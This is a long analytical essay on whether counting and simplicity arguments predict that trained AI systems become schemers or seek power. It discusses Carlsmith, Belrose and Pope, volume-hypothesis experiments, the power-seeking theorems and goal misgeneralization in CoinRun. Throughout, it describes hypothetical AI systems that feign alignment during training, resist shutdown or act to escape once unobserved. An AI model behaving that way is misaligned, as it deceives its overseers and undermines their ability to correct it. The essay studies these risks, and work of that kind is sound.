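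Solomonoff's method for prediction depends much less on the choice of language. Someone who predicts the next bit gets to see it whatever they predicted, and if a program generates the sequence, the number of mistakes is bounded. Changing the language changes this bound only by a constant. AIXI, by contrast, sees the results only of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter conclude that there can be no invariance theorem for AIXI, and describe it as "a relative theory". They show that a proposed measure of intelligence, which averages an agent's rewards over all computable environments, also depends heavily on the language. With a suitable choice of language, an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

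These theorems show that universality is a very weak requirement on a language. Every language in the constructions is universal and allows for every computable environment. The theorems do not show that any actual AI system will behave badly.

### Looking for a natural language

Leike and Hutter suggest that the languages in their proofs are unnatural, and look for a test that would exclude them. One attempt, by Markus Müller, failed because the probability distribution it required does not exist. Müller used the lengths of the programs that let one universal machine simulate another to set the probabilities of moving from machine to machine, then looked for a distribution over machines that such moves would leave unchanged. That distribution would have given more probability to machines that are easy to simulate, without anyone choosing a favourite.

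We could instead accept only languages with short interpreters to and from some reference language, which would limit how much bias anyone could introduce. But the language behind the 99% dogmatic prior could still pass this test. It needs only seven extra bits to run the reference language's programs, and an interpreter in the other direction has to describe the rule of behaviour, which can be as short as "do nothing". Leike and Hutter also point out that someone has to choose the reference language, so the test only moves the problem.

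Perhaps the sensible languages agree in practice about what is simple. *Scheming AIs*, a report by the AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith, uses the name "simplicity realism" for the view that simplicity is an objective property that different languages all measure imperfectly. Carlsmith has the impression that different measures of complexity often lead to similar conclusions, but notes that this could have many explanations and prefers not to assume simplicity realism. Familiar languages such as Python may agree because people designed them to make the same familiar tasks easy, much as most human languages have a short word for water because people mention it often.

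A forecaster could still check whether goals that favour seeking power get most of the weight in every widely used programming language. That claim would be more modest than one about simplicity itself, but still hard to test, because nobody can calculate Kolmogorov complexity (K) in general. A shorter program that is still running might yet output the goal, and there is no general way to tell whether it will ever stop.

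### Is simplicity another way of counting?

Arguments about simplicity and counting have mostly concerned scheming, in which an AI system pretends during training to share its developers' aims so that it can gain power later. According to a counting argument, many different goals could motivate scheming, but only a few specific goals would make a system honestly do what its trainers want. According to a simplicity argument, a schemer can have almost any goal, so training can give it a very simple one.

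These arguments may fit together. According to Carlsmith, Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, imagines that training selects a model with a probability proportional to its simplicity. One could then estimate the probability of getting a schemer by comparing the simplest schemer with the simplest alternative, or by counting the models of each kind.

Suppose a memory has space for 100 bits, and we toss a coin to set each one. A program that needs 10 bits leaves 90 free, so 2⁹⁰ of the possible contents run that program, with junk after its end, while a program that needs 30 bits leaves 70 free, so only 2⁷⁰ of the contents run it. Counting every possible content equally therefore gives the shorter program 2²⁰ times the share of the longer one, the same ratio as weighting each program by 2 to the minus its length.

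The same calculation makes a large difference to Arbital's count of programs between 20 and 1,000 bits long. More than 99.9% of the strings in that range have more than 990 bits. If the language ignores whatever follows the end of a program, a goal that needs 30 bits has a vast number of long versions, and counting programs is close to weighting goals by simplicity. If every bit has to do something, nearly all the programs are close to 1,000 bits long, and most of those counted have complicated goals.

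Hubinger and others defended the link between counting and simplicity in online discussions of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope. A critic there asked what counting adds once we have weighted the possibilities. We can infer that your lottery ticket will probably lose from the fact that most tickets lose, but only because every ticket has the same chance. If a coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, we can be confident that its bias is close to 0.6, even though almost every possible value is far from 0.6. The reply was that we can still count if we multiply each possibility by its weight.

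Both sides are right about the arithmetic. A weighted count is a valid way to find a probability, but the weights now have to supply the probabilities, as equal chances did for the lottery tickets. *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* defines Solomonoff's prior as the probability of getting a given output when fair coin tosses supply a universal machine's input. A simplicity weighting is therefore uneven over goals but uniform over the bits of a program, and changing the language is a redescription, like measuring the cubes by volume instead of edge length. To treat the weights as probabilities, we still need a reason to spread probability evenly over the bits of this particular language.

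### Does "simple" just mean "likely"?

Belrose and Pope raise a different problem for simplicity arguments. Short descriptions imply high probability if the language is efficient, which means it gives short codes to likely hypotheses. But then "simple" just means "likely", so we cannot use our intuitions about simplicity to find out what is likely.

We can build an efficient language for any set of beliefs. Suppose we think that a robot has a 1/2 chance of wanting sorted parcels, a 1/4 chance of wanting a clean floor and a 1/4 chance of wanting to be off. If we give these goals the codes 0, 10 and 11, their weights 2^(−length) equal those probabilities. If we instead think that the robot has a 1/2 chance of wanting to be off, we can give that goal the code 0.

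Carlsmith calls this "trivial simplicity" and contrasts it with Occam's razor, the claim that hypotheses that are simpler by some independent standard are more likely to be true. In Carlsmith's example, each of a thousand people in a town is equally likely to be the murderer. "The murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" only because more suspects fit it.

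If we fix a language before asking which goals are likely, weighting by simplicity gives a definite, uneven measure, and it may well imply that most of the weight falls on goals that favour seeking power. But then we need evidence that AI systems acquire goals with these probabilities. Occam's razor cannot provide it, even if it is a good guide to the world. Carlsmith observes that a bias towards simplicity may help people and neural networks make predictions because real patterns tend to be simple. But unless some form of moral realism is true, there are no "true goals" for a system to discover. Training might still favour simple goals as a side effect of a general simplicity bias, which researchers have measured in some networks, but this is a claim about training and not about the space of goals.

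Carlsmith also considers what a strong preference for simplicity would predict. Suppose "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a system that already understands the world. If training strongly favours simple goals, and the route it takes doesn't affect which goal results, then a system trained to collect gold coins would end up with the hydrogen goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because the route probably does affect the result.

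The relevant length may also be much shorter than it first appears. A capable system has to understand honesty whether or not it values honesty, so its goal may only need to point to the concept it already has instead of describing it in full. If there are 2⁵⁰ concepts to choose from, about a thousand trillion, a pointer needs no more than 50 bits on average. Carlsmith supposes that each bit uses one parameter (a number that training adjusts). Choosing the simplest goal instead of an average one would then save at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

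Under the weighting 2^(−K), the same 50 bits would make the average goal about a thousand trillion times less likely than a goal with a pointer of almost no length. If training only tends to save parameters when they are scarce, the difference may be too small to matter. Choosing a better language can't settle which is closer to the truth, because that depends on how strongly training responds to length.

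## What changes if trained networks are counted instead of goals?

Training a neural network means adjusting a long list of numbers, called its weights, until the network does well on a set of examples. A computer can store only finitely many versions of this list, so someone who wants to predict what training will produce could try counting weight settings, without first listing possible goals. This idea became important in the dispute about schemers, AI systems that only pretend to share their trainers' aims.

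### Strict and hazy counts of schemers

In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith imagines that trainers reward a system for each gold coin it collects during an episode, roughly the period they score. A non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal to do well. It must want the coins, something that nearly always comes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness over all time, or almost anything else that extends beyond the episode. If scheming is a good strategy, any of these goals gives it a reason to collect coins for now. So schemers seem to outnumber non-schemers among the systems that would do well in training. In the strict counting argument, this is enough to conclude that training will probably produce a schemer, unless we know something further.

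Carlsmith doubts this inference because it treats training as equally likely to select any individual system. Suppose Bob ate out in a town with ten Chinese restaurants and one Mexican restaurant. Spreading probability evenly over restaurants gives a 10/11 chance that he ate Chinese food, but spreading it evenly over cuisines gives 1/2. If Bob chose a cuisine first, the number of restaurants may hardly matter. Training may likewise favour one kind of system over another, regardless of how many systems of each kind there are.

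Training might easily overcome even an enormous majority of schemer-like goals. If there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal, and each training step can at least halve the set of remaining goals, a hundred steps could offset that majority. As Carlsmith understands it, training a very large network may take more than a million steps.

Carlsmith actually relies on a hazy argument. There seem to be lots of ways for a system to become a schemer and still get a high reward, so without a strong reason to think that training avoids them, we should take the possibility seriously. The number of ways matters somewhat to this argument, and Carlsmith would take less seriously the possibility that a system games its training to get pay rises for the laboratory's staff. But the number does not translate into a definite probability, and Carlsmith admits that the argument is unprincipled and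 informal. After taking many other considerations into account, Carlsmith's report puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system of somewhat better than human ability, trained by standard methods.

### The overfitting parody

Belrose and Pope answered with a parody in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, published in 2024. A network generalises if it does well on examples it didn't see in training, and overfits if it does well only on those it saw. To generalise, it has to compute a fairly specific function (a rule that gives an output for every input), whereas to overfit it only has to get the training examples right and can do anything on other inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so unless we know something further, training will probably produce a network that overfits.

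One example is a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add numbers of up to four digits. There are 10,000 such numbers, which makes 100 million possible pairs, and the sums can take 19,999 values. A function gives one of these values to each pair, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 functions. Of these, 19,999^99,999,008 get all 992 problems in the training set right, a number with about 430 million digits.

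Choosing one of the remaining functions at random, with equal probability, is the same as guessing the answer to each of the other 99,999,008 problems independently. A typical function would get about 5,000 of them right, or 0.005%, whereas the trained networks did generalise.

Networks can compute functions that fit their training data but generalise badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues produced "poisoned" networks by rewarding them for mistakes on a separate set of examples. These networks were almost perfect on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Belrose and Pope reproduce a plot in which weight settings that generalise badly surround the path that ordinary training took to a setting with 98.5% accuracy on new data. They add that wider networks, which can compute more functions, usually generalise better than narrow ones.

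The parody has the same form as the strict argument, so that form is not reliable. Belrose and Pope conclude that the principle of indifference is at fault wherever anyone applies it. But the failure could also have a narrower explanation. Giving every function the same probability rules out learning from the start, as it did with the sequences of honey badgers, because anything that learns from examples must favour some functions over others. This count was therefore bound to fail, though a different way of counting might still work.

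### Functions and weight settings

Each weight setting computes exactly one function, so counting functions and counting weight settings are two ways of measuring the same space. They can give different answers because some functions correspond to far more settings than others.

The smallest example is a network with two weights, a and b. Its input x is either 0 or 1, and its output is 1 if ax + b is positive and 0 otherwise. The output therefore depends on whether b is positive when x is 0, and on whether a + b is positive when x is 1.

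Suppose a and b are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. Then b is positive half the time. For a given positive b, the chance that a + b is also positive is (1 + b)/2, which averages 3/4 as b runs from 0 to 1. The function that always gives 1 therefore has a share of 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. The other shares follow in the same way.

| Output for input 0 | Output for input 1 | Share if we count functions | Share if we count weight settings |
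|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| 1 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 0 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Suppose this network controls the warehouse robot. The input is 0 during training and 1 afterwards, and the robot sorts parcels when the output is 1. Two functions are consistent with the robot sorting parcels during training. If we count functions, the chance that it will stop sorting after training is 1/2, so its good behaviour during training is no evidence of what it will do afterwards. The chance is only 1/4 if we count weight settings instead.

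But there is also more than one way to describe the weights. Let c = a + b. An engineer could build a network that computes the same four functions with b and c as its weights, one for each input. If b and c are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, each function again has a share of 1/4.

The range of each weight also affects the result. If a runs from −10 to 10 and b still runs from −1 to 1, the chance that the robot stops sorting after training rises from 25% to 47.5%. If a runs only from −0.1 to 0.1, the chance falls to 2.5%.

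For a real network, we have a reason to prefer one of these descriptions. Engineers decide which quantities are the weights, and they usually start training by drawing each weight at random from a distribution they have chosen. This is like knowing how the worker sets the dial in the cube factory. However, that distribution describes networks before training, and we want to know about networks after training.

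### Does training follow volume?

The volume of a function is the share of weight settings that compute it, usually measured under the distribution from which the starting weights are drawn. According to the volume hypothesis, among the settings that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up much more space than those that generalise badly, which is the main reason training finds them.

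Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, tested whether training finds functions in proportion to their volume. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) is the standard training method, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to reduce errors on a small batch of examples. For each test, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks, stopped each one once it made no mistakes on the training data, and identified its function by the labels it gave to some new examples. They compared how often each function appeared with how often it would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the settings that fit the data. They estimated the frequencies for randomly drawn weights with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks.

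The two sets of frequencies agreed closely for several types of network, on data that included handwritten digits and film reviews. The test was demanding because the functions' estimated probabilities varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Changing the training method or batch size also had an effect, but a smaller one.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, worked with functions small enough to study in more detail. Their networks had seven inputs, each 0 or 1, and gave an output of 0 or 1. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, and so 2¹²⁸ functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. In 100 million random weight settings, simple functions came up far more often than complex ones. (They measured complexity by how far a compression method could shorten the list of 128 outputs.)

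They also trained networks on 64 of the combinations and tested them on the other 64. They compared the networks with a learner that chooses with equal probability among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data. That learner did no better than chance, while the networks did much better on simple functions but poorly on very complex ones.

Drawing the starting weights from a distribution eight times as wide weakened the preference for simple functions, and the networks generalised worse. Even then, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. These results are for one type of network, and the width hardly mattered for another common type. As in the example with two weights, a function's volume can depend on a choice that engineers make before training.

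In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) started from a trained network's weights and moved in random directions until its outputs changed by more than a small amount. They used the distances to estimate the size of the region where the outputs stay nearly the same. For a small language model called Pythia 31M, the estimated chance of landing in this region by drawing starting weights at random was about 1 in 10^360,000,000.

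Measuring regions by the starting distribution gives them finite sizes. In a set of digit images, some pixels are never used, so the weights attached to them can take any value without changing the outputs. The region around such a network is therefore infinite when measured by ordinary volume.

A poisoned image classifier ended up in a smaller region than an ordinary one, as the volume hypothesis predicts, although its region had been larger for much of training. But the size of one region doesn't give the total volume of all the networks that behave badly. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (*Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, 2025) point out that the regions training finds need not be especially large if there are many of them. Scherlis and Belrose also think training probably doesn't sample weight settings exactly in proportion to their volume, and they defend weaker versions of the hypothesis.

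The most direct test is to draw weights at random until they fit the training data, then measure how well the network generalises. Peleg and Hein did this in 2024 with up to 32 training examples, and the resulting networks generalised worse than trained ones. In 2026, Yang and colleagues used a different method with much more data and found that typical weight settings with few training errors often generalised about as well as trained networks, or better.

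Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They used networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1, so the volume of a set of networks is the number of weight settings in it. Their smallest network had 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings, too many to check one by one.

They estimated the numbers with the Wang–Landau algorithm. It moves through the settings by flipping a few weights at a time and keeps a running estimate of how many settings have each combination of training and test accuracy. It is less likely to accept a move to a combination with a high estimate, so it also spends time on rare ones. When it visits all the combinations about equally often, the estimates are roughly right.

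The table gives their results for the smallest network, which sorts images into ten classes. The third column shows the most common test accuracy among the settings that classify every training example correctly. The fourth shows the accuracy after gradient descent on the whole training set at once.

| Images | Training examples | Typical setting that fits | After gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
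|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
| Digits | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| Digits | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |
| Clothing | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 |
| Clothing | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 |
| Clothing | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 |

Choosing evenly among functions would give about 10% accuracy in every row. Choosing evenly among weight settings gives much higher accuracy, so most of the bad functions that the parody counts must have very little volume. But even a correct count of weight settings would have led us to expect a worse network than training produced. The number of settings falls steeply on either side of the typical accuracy, so a network that reaches 88.5% is very unusual among those that fit the same 600 examples.

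The gap usually shrinks with more data, but for a deeper network trained on digits, it grew from 8.3 to 12.6 points between 300 and 600 examples. Pakman and colleagues caution that their networks are much smaller than modern ones and, unlike most networks, have weights limited to two values. In all these experiments, researchers measured accuracy or similarity of outputs, which is much easier than finding out whether a network is a schemer.

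### Counting schemers by their weights

Hubinger accepted that counting functions would wrongly predict overfitting, but replied that the counting arguments he favoured had always been about programs or weight settings. A great many of these implement the same simple function.

The addition problems illustrate the reply. Suppose a program for addition takes up 1,000 bits of memory, while one that stores the 992 training sums separately needs more than 14,000 bits for the sums alone. As with the 100-bit memory, each extra bit a program leaves free doubles its share, so programs that add have at least 2^13,000 times the share of programs that store the sums. If we count this way, we should expect networks to generalise.

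A count of this kind could still favour schemers. A reader of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* imagines a program that contains the words "the goal is", followed by leftover bits that determine the goal, whatever they happen to be. A program for a helpful system must also spell out "helpfulness", which leaves fewer bits free to vary and so allows fewer such programs.

However, a schemer also has to work out when to pretend, which may take extra code. If specifying the right goal takes 50 bits and the extra code takes 30, schemers have about a million (2²⁰) times the share of helpful systems. If the extra code takes 70 bits, the advantage is reversed. Nobody knows these numbers for a real network. The reader thinks that any powerful system will already be able to plan and deceive, so little extra code may be needed, but concedes that deception takes more computation than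 honesty.

Hubinger agrees that we don't understand the space of weights well enough to do the count effectively. Turner, who had commented on a draft of the parody, is more sceptical. Turner thinks the right question is what volume of weight space leads to scheming, but that answering it is much harder than counting functions, because one would have to allow for every way of implementing each function, including the symmetries of the network. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, along with their connections, usually changes the weights but never the function. Turner thinks that until someone answers that question, counting provides practically no evidence of scheming.

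In the comments on *counting arguments in ai safety*, the reader who proposed the billion-dollar bet also imagined a language model with a quadrillion layers. The reader expected that only a vanishingly small fraction of the weight settings that made it superintelligent would also make it friendly. The author thought this was a more reasonable starting point than weighting goals by the length of their descriptions, but expected it to give a less pessimistic answer. Both relied on intuition, because neither had a way to calculate the fraction.

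Belrose makes a similar demand of the hazy argument. The claim that there are "lots of ways" to get a schemer should mean that schemers have a large measure, so anyone who makes it has to specify the measure and provide evidence that it is large for schemers. Belrose thinks the evidence points the other way. Under fairly weak assumptions, the distribution of starting weights favours functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change slightly, whereas a schemer would have to change its behaviour dramatically when it noticed a subtle sign that it could escape. But useful systems also have to respond to small differences. For example, language models learn to deal with the word "not", which can reverse the correct answer when added to a question.

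Carlsmith replied to the parody with another story about Bob. Suppose Bob's city has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. It also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. We learn that Bob played golf last week, so counting places would have misled us about how he spent his free time. But this gives us little reason to be confident that he will avoid Chinese restaurants. Similarly, learning that training avoids overfitting tells us little about schemers unless the same preference also rules them out.

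The parody shows that "more" doesn't imply "likely", but the success of neural networks doesn't show that training avoids schemers. A schemer also generalises well on ordinary test examples, because it has a reason to do well on them.

But Carlsmith's reply doesn't settle how much weight the possibility deserves. As with the lists of outcomes, spreading probability evenly gives schemers 1/2 if non-schemers count as one kind of system, but 1/20 if they count as 19. Both figures may count as substantial, so the hazy conclusion is less sensitive to the description than the strict one, but dividing non-schemers into enough kinds would make the probability of schemers negligible.

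Belrose and Pope put the chance that schemers emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Rejecting the principle of indifference cannot justify this number, because it only removes a reason to expect schemers. Justifying a probability that low requires evidence that training works against schemers.

### Do goals explain behaviour?

Huemer's rule, which applies the principle of indifference only to the quantities that explain the others, might justify counting goals. If a system's goal explains its behaviour, we could spread probability evenly over goals but not over functions, which only describe behaviour. Counting schemers would then be legitimate even though counting overfitting functions is not. Belrose and Pope reject the rule, but they think many people who worry about scheming rely on something like it, so they argue that goals are not basic in the way the rule requires.

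Belrose and Pope call the view that goals are basic "goal realism". It suits a system with a separate "goal slot". Someone could replace the slot's contents without changing anything else, and the system would immediately pursue the new goal just as skilfully. Belrose and Pope prefer "goal reductionism", the view that a system learns many habits that different situations trigger, and that describing it as having a goal only summarises the resulting behaviour.

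Goal slots are inefficient, they argue, because a system that could pursue any goal would have to store a lot of information that is useless for its current one. Training a whole network for a task usually works better than assembling it from reusable parts. Even a system with an explicit internal objective might not behave as if it had that goal. In their example, a language model proposes many plans for a surgical operation, and a second program picks the plan that it rates least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough proposals, the system would find plans that exploit the rating program's mistakes, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than start blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling operations.

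This example shows that an objective inside a system isn't necessarily the goal of the whole system. But the rating program in the example has learned only to tell past plans apart, so the example is weaker evidence about a system whose trainers reward it for completing long projects in the world.

Belrose and Pope also argue that behaviour is more basic than goals because a system's goal cannot change without changing what the system would do in some possible situation. This does not settle which explains the other. A car's average speed over 100 miles cannot change without changing how long the drive takes, but on Huemer's account the speed still explains the time. Goals do seem to explain some behaviour. In Carlsmith's example, someone buys a flight to New York because they want to go there and can see that the flight will get them there. A system could plan this way without a separate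 goal slot.

Goal reductionism would not remove the original problem either. The philosopher Jerry Fodor asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots, which are nearly always flies where it lives. Belrose and Pope deny that the frog has a goal precise enough to settle this. But we still want to know whether the frog will snap at a black pellet rolled past it. Many patterns of behaviour would catch real flies equally well but differ in whether the frog snaps at the pellet, so we need a way to tell which patterns are likely, whether or not we call them goals.

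Even if goal realism is true, Huemer's rule does not support counting goals. The rule applies to the most basic explanation we have, and a trained network has one goal rather than another because of causes that include its starting weights, its training examples and the procedure that adjusted the weights. These would also explain the contents of a goal slot if the network had one. Under this rule, we should therefore work out probabilities for goals from probabilities for these causes. We don't need the principle of indifference for the starting weights, because engineers chose their distribution.

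## Can the training process supply the measure?

Knowing the physical process behind a problem can settle a question that the problem's description leaves open. Bertrand's problem, for example, has one answer if somebody picks the chord by spinning a needle at the edge of a disc. AI systems also get their goals from a process, so perhaps we should ask how often training produces a system that seeks power, rather than what share of possible goals favour power.

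People agree about the odds of dice and roulette wheels without knowing much about how anyone throws or spins them. If we could explain why, the same explanation might work for training. We might then be able to answer the question without the detailed knowledge of training it seems to require.

### Why a wheel has even odds

Suppose a wheel has red and black sections of equal size, a fixed pointer shows the result when the wheel stops, and the result depends only on the speed of the spin. A slightly faster spin carries the wheel slightly further, so the result alternates between black and red in narrow bands as the speed rises.

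Two people know only a wheel's maximum speed. One spreads probability evenly over its speed, and the other spreads it evenly over its energy, which is proportional to the square of the speed. If the speed range is divided into 2n equally wide bands that alternate between black and red, and the slowest band is black, the first person gives red a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 1/2 + 1/(4n).

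| Bands of each colour | Red, if speed has an even spread | Red, if energy has an even spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 5 | 50% | 55% |
| 50 | 50% | 50.5% |
| 500 | 50% | 50.05% |

With one band of each colour, the problem is the same as in the cube factory, with speed in place of edge length and energy in place of face area. The disagreement almost disappears when there are 500 of each, because each red band is then nearly as probable as the black band next to it, whichever scale is used.

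This way of explaining odds is called the method of arbitrary functions. In *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces* (2012), Rosenthal traces the idea to von Kries's 1886 book. Poincaré gave the first rigorous treatment of the wheel in 1896, and Eberhard Hopf developed the method systematically in the 1930s.

Strevens sets out two conditions in *Probability Out Of Determinism*. The wheel must be "microconstant", which means that about the same proportion of the speeds in any small range give red. The probability density of the speeds must be nearly flat across each small range. The probability of red is then close to that proportion, whatever the overall shape of the density. If a third of the wheel is red instead of half, the probability is about 1/3.

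We give red and black equal probabilities because we know, or assume, that the sections are the same size. Rosenthal stresses that these odds do not come from ignorance, which explains only why we can't predict a particular spin.

The method still needs some information about the speeds. A machine that pushed the wheel exactly the same way every time could produce red on every spin. If we measured speed on a scale that made every red band three times as wide as every black one, an even spread over that scale would give red a probability of 3/4. Strevens notes that whether a wheel is microconstant depends on how we measure its starting conditions.

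Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, agrees that the method "requires some probabilistic materials to work with", and finds them in reasonable initial degrees of belief. Strevens relies instead on facts about how people spin a wheel. In nearly any long series of spins, the speeds are distributed smoothly, and they would have been even if the person had spun the wheel at other times. We would need to know much more than this to predict a spin, but it is still knowledge about people rather than a consequence of ignorance.

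### Is training like spinning a wheel?

Engineers choose the distribution of a network's random starting weights, so there is a definite probability that a given training procedure will produce a network with a certain property. They can estimate that probability by repeating the run, without listing the possible goals. If they train 1,000 warehouse robots this way and 40 resist being switched off, the probability for that procedure is about 4%.

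A wheel's odds also stay the same when a different person spins it. Rosenthal points out that if the proportion of red varied from one range of speeds to another, people could influence how often red came up. They can't do this with a good wheel. But the purpose of training is to influence the result, and engineers choose the examples, the rewards and the rule for adjusting the weights because they expect these choices to affect what the network does.

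Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to play simple video games. An agent's apparent goal was consistent across different random starts, but changing some of the training levels changed the goal. The agents were fairly predictable for a given set of levels but had no stable odds across different sets, whereas a wheel gives unpredictable results with stable odds. The method of arbitrary functions therefore gives no reason to expect one probability of seeking power that holds for all ways of training.

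### Helping or robbing an old lady

If goals come from training, we may learn little about what an agent will do by counting rearrangements of its values. Thorstad argues that such rearrangements are "motivationally inert" because an agent acts on its own values, not on permuted versions of them. The count would be relevant only if an agent that wants to be shut down could easily have ended up with one of the permuted sets of values after slightly different training.

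Thorstad tests this idea by imagining a choice between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Thorstad values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping these numbers gives a person who would rather rob her, so half of the arrangements favour robbery. But this does not show that Thorstad could easily have grown up with the swapped values.

Two more options are blackmailing her, valued at −150, and murdering her, valued at −500. There are 24 ways to assign the four numbers to the four actions, and in 18 of them a crime has the highest value. With 99 possible crimes, 99% of the arrangements would give a crime the highest value. Yet thinking of more crimes hardly makes anyone more likely to become a criminal. An upbringing that teaches a child not to rob people usually also teaches the child not to blackmail or murder them, so these values do not vary independently.

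The example is convincing partly because we know so much about how people grow up. Thorstad extends it to AI by arguing that a superintelligent system could conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity even if its training data and capacity for moral learning were nowhere near perfect. Thorstad also asked the language model GPT-4o what it would do if it were a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, the model rejected the idea on moral grounds.

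This is evidence that the model can recognise a bad plan, but a system can understand morality without acting on it. Thorstad's argument removes a reason to expect dangerous values. To show that they are unlikely, we would need evidence that training reliably instils better ones.

### Goals that fit the training

Training may leave much about an agent's goals undecided. Suppose an agent learns a video game that rewards it for collecting a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level. An agent whose goal is to get the coin and one whose goal is to reach the end will behave identically throughout training.

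Perhaps we should therefore count only the goals that fit the training. The 2021 power-seeking theorem covered optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues left its extension to learned policies for future work. Krakovna and Kramar (2023) attempted such an extension in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, using Turner and Tadepalli's later retargetability result.

Krakovna and Kramar define the training-compatible goal set as all the reward functions for which the agent's actions during training were the best available. They put the agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or do something else. It cannot return to any state it visited in training, so rearranging the rewards of the states it can now reach would not have changed its behaviour in training. Every such rearrangement of a compatible goal is therefore also compatible.

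Suppose the warehouse robot arrives at a new warehouse with three workplaces, each of which it can visit repeatedly. If shutting down is best under some reward function, "off" must have a higher reward than any workplace. Swapping the reward of "off" with that of any workplace then makes staying on better. Each compatible goal that favours shutdown therefore has three compatible counterparts that favour staying on, so at least 3/4 of the compatible goals favour staying on. With n workplaces, the share is at least n/(n + 1).

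To turn this share into a probability, Krakovna and Kramar assume the agent learns a goal and that training selects it uniformly at random from the compatible set. They also assume that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that the agent cares enough about later rewards, and that no reward is negative. They list these as simplifying assumptions and hope future work will relax some of them.

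The ban on negative rewards matters a great deal, because without it every arrangement of the rewards can favour shutdown. Suppose the robot loses 1 point for every hour at any workplace and 2 points, once, for shutting down. If it cares enough about the future, it will shut down. It will still do so if we swap the 2 with any of the 1s, because a single loss is better than an endless series of them.

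Assuming a uniform choice causes a deeper problem. The bound of n/(n + 1) depends only on the states in the new situation, so it would be the same after an hour of training as after a thousand years. Choosing uniformly among the compatible goals rules out learning anything about unvisited states from visited ones. Counting the functions that fit a set of addition problems had the same flaw, and it led to the wrong prediction that networks would fail on new sums. The share also depends on how we list the states, as with the 2021 theorem.

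*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) argues that a schemer, which only pretends to share its trainers' aims, gets a high reward for behaving well during training, and that this reward reinforces the goals that led to the good behaviour. This would explain how such goals could survive training once a system has them. But an honest system that gets the same reward has its goals reinforced too, so the argument does not establish which kind of system training is more likely to produce.

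### Moving the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on the coin game, CoinRun, with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested it with the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

They then placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, which made the agent much more likely to go for the coin in tests. Doing this in more levels helped further. An enormous number of reward functions were still compatible with the training. One such function rewards the coin only in the positions seen in training. If training selected uniformly among all of these functions, moving the coin in a few levels should have made little difference to the agent's behaviour in new levels.

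Training can also favour one goal when the examples don't. In another experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, and the researchers then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. "Go to yellow things" and "go to lines" fit the training equally well, so indifference between them would predict an even split. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials. (This leaves out cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.)

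It is not always clear which goal to count. The CoinRun agent has one part that chooses actions and another that estimates future reward. The estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall at the end of a level. But when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran straight through it in all 114 cases. The part that chooses actions seemed to have learned "move right" instead.

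In one game, an agent seemed to treat keys as a final goal, although they were useful only for opening chests. The agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which used up a key. It trained with twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it had no use for the extra ones. This is a small example of an agent pursuing more resources than its task requires, but the behaviour came from a particular shortage during training. Thorstad expects such mistakes to become rarer as systems become more capable and learn from a wider range of situations.

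Later experiments found that the coin result depends on the details of training:

- *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which coins spread evenly over the rightmost 20% of the level were enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.
- *CoinRun* (2023), a paper about the same game, describes an agent that trained only with the coin at the end. In tests it got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent, and it didn't seem to be looking for the coin. A different algorithm did learn to seek it. That algorithm went on learning in the test levels, but got no reward information there.
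- Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, used three new maze games. With standard training, about 10% of the levels had to distinguish the intended goal from its rival in two of the games, and about 1% in the third.

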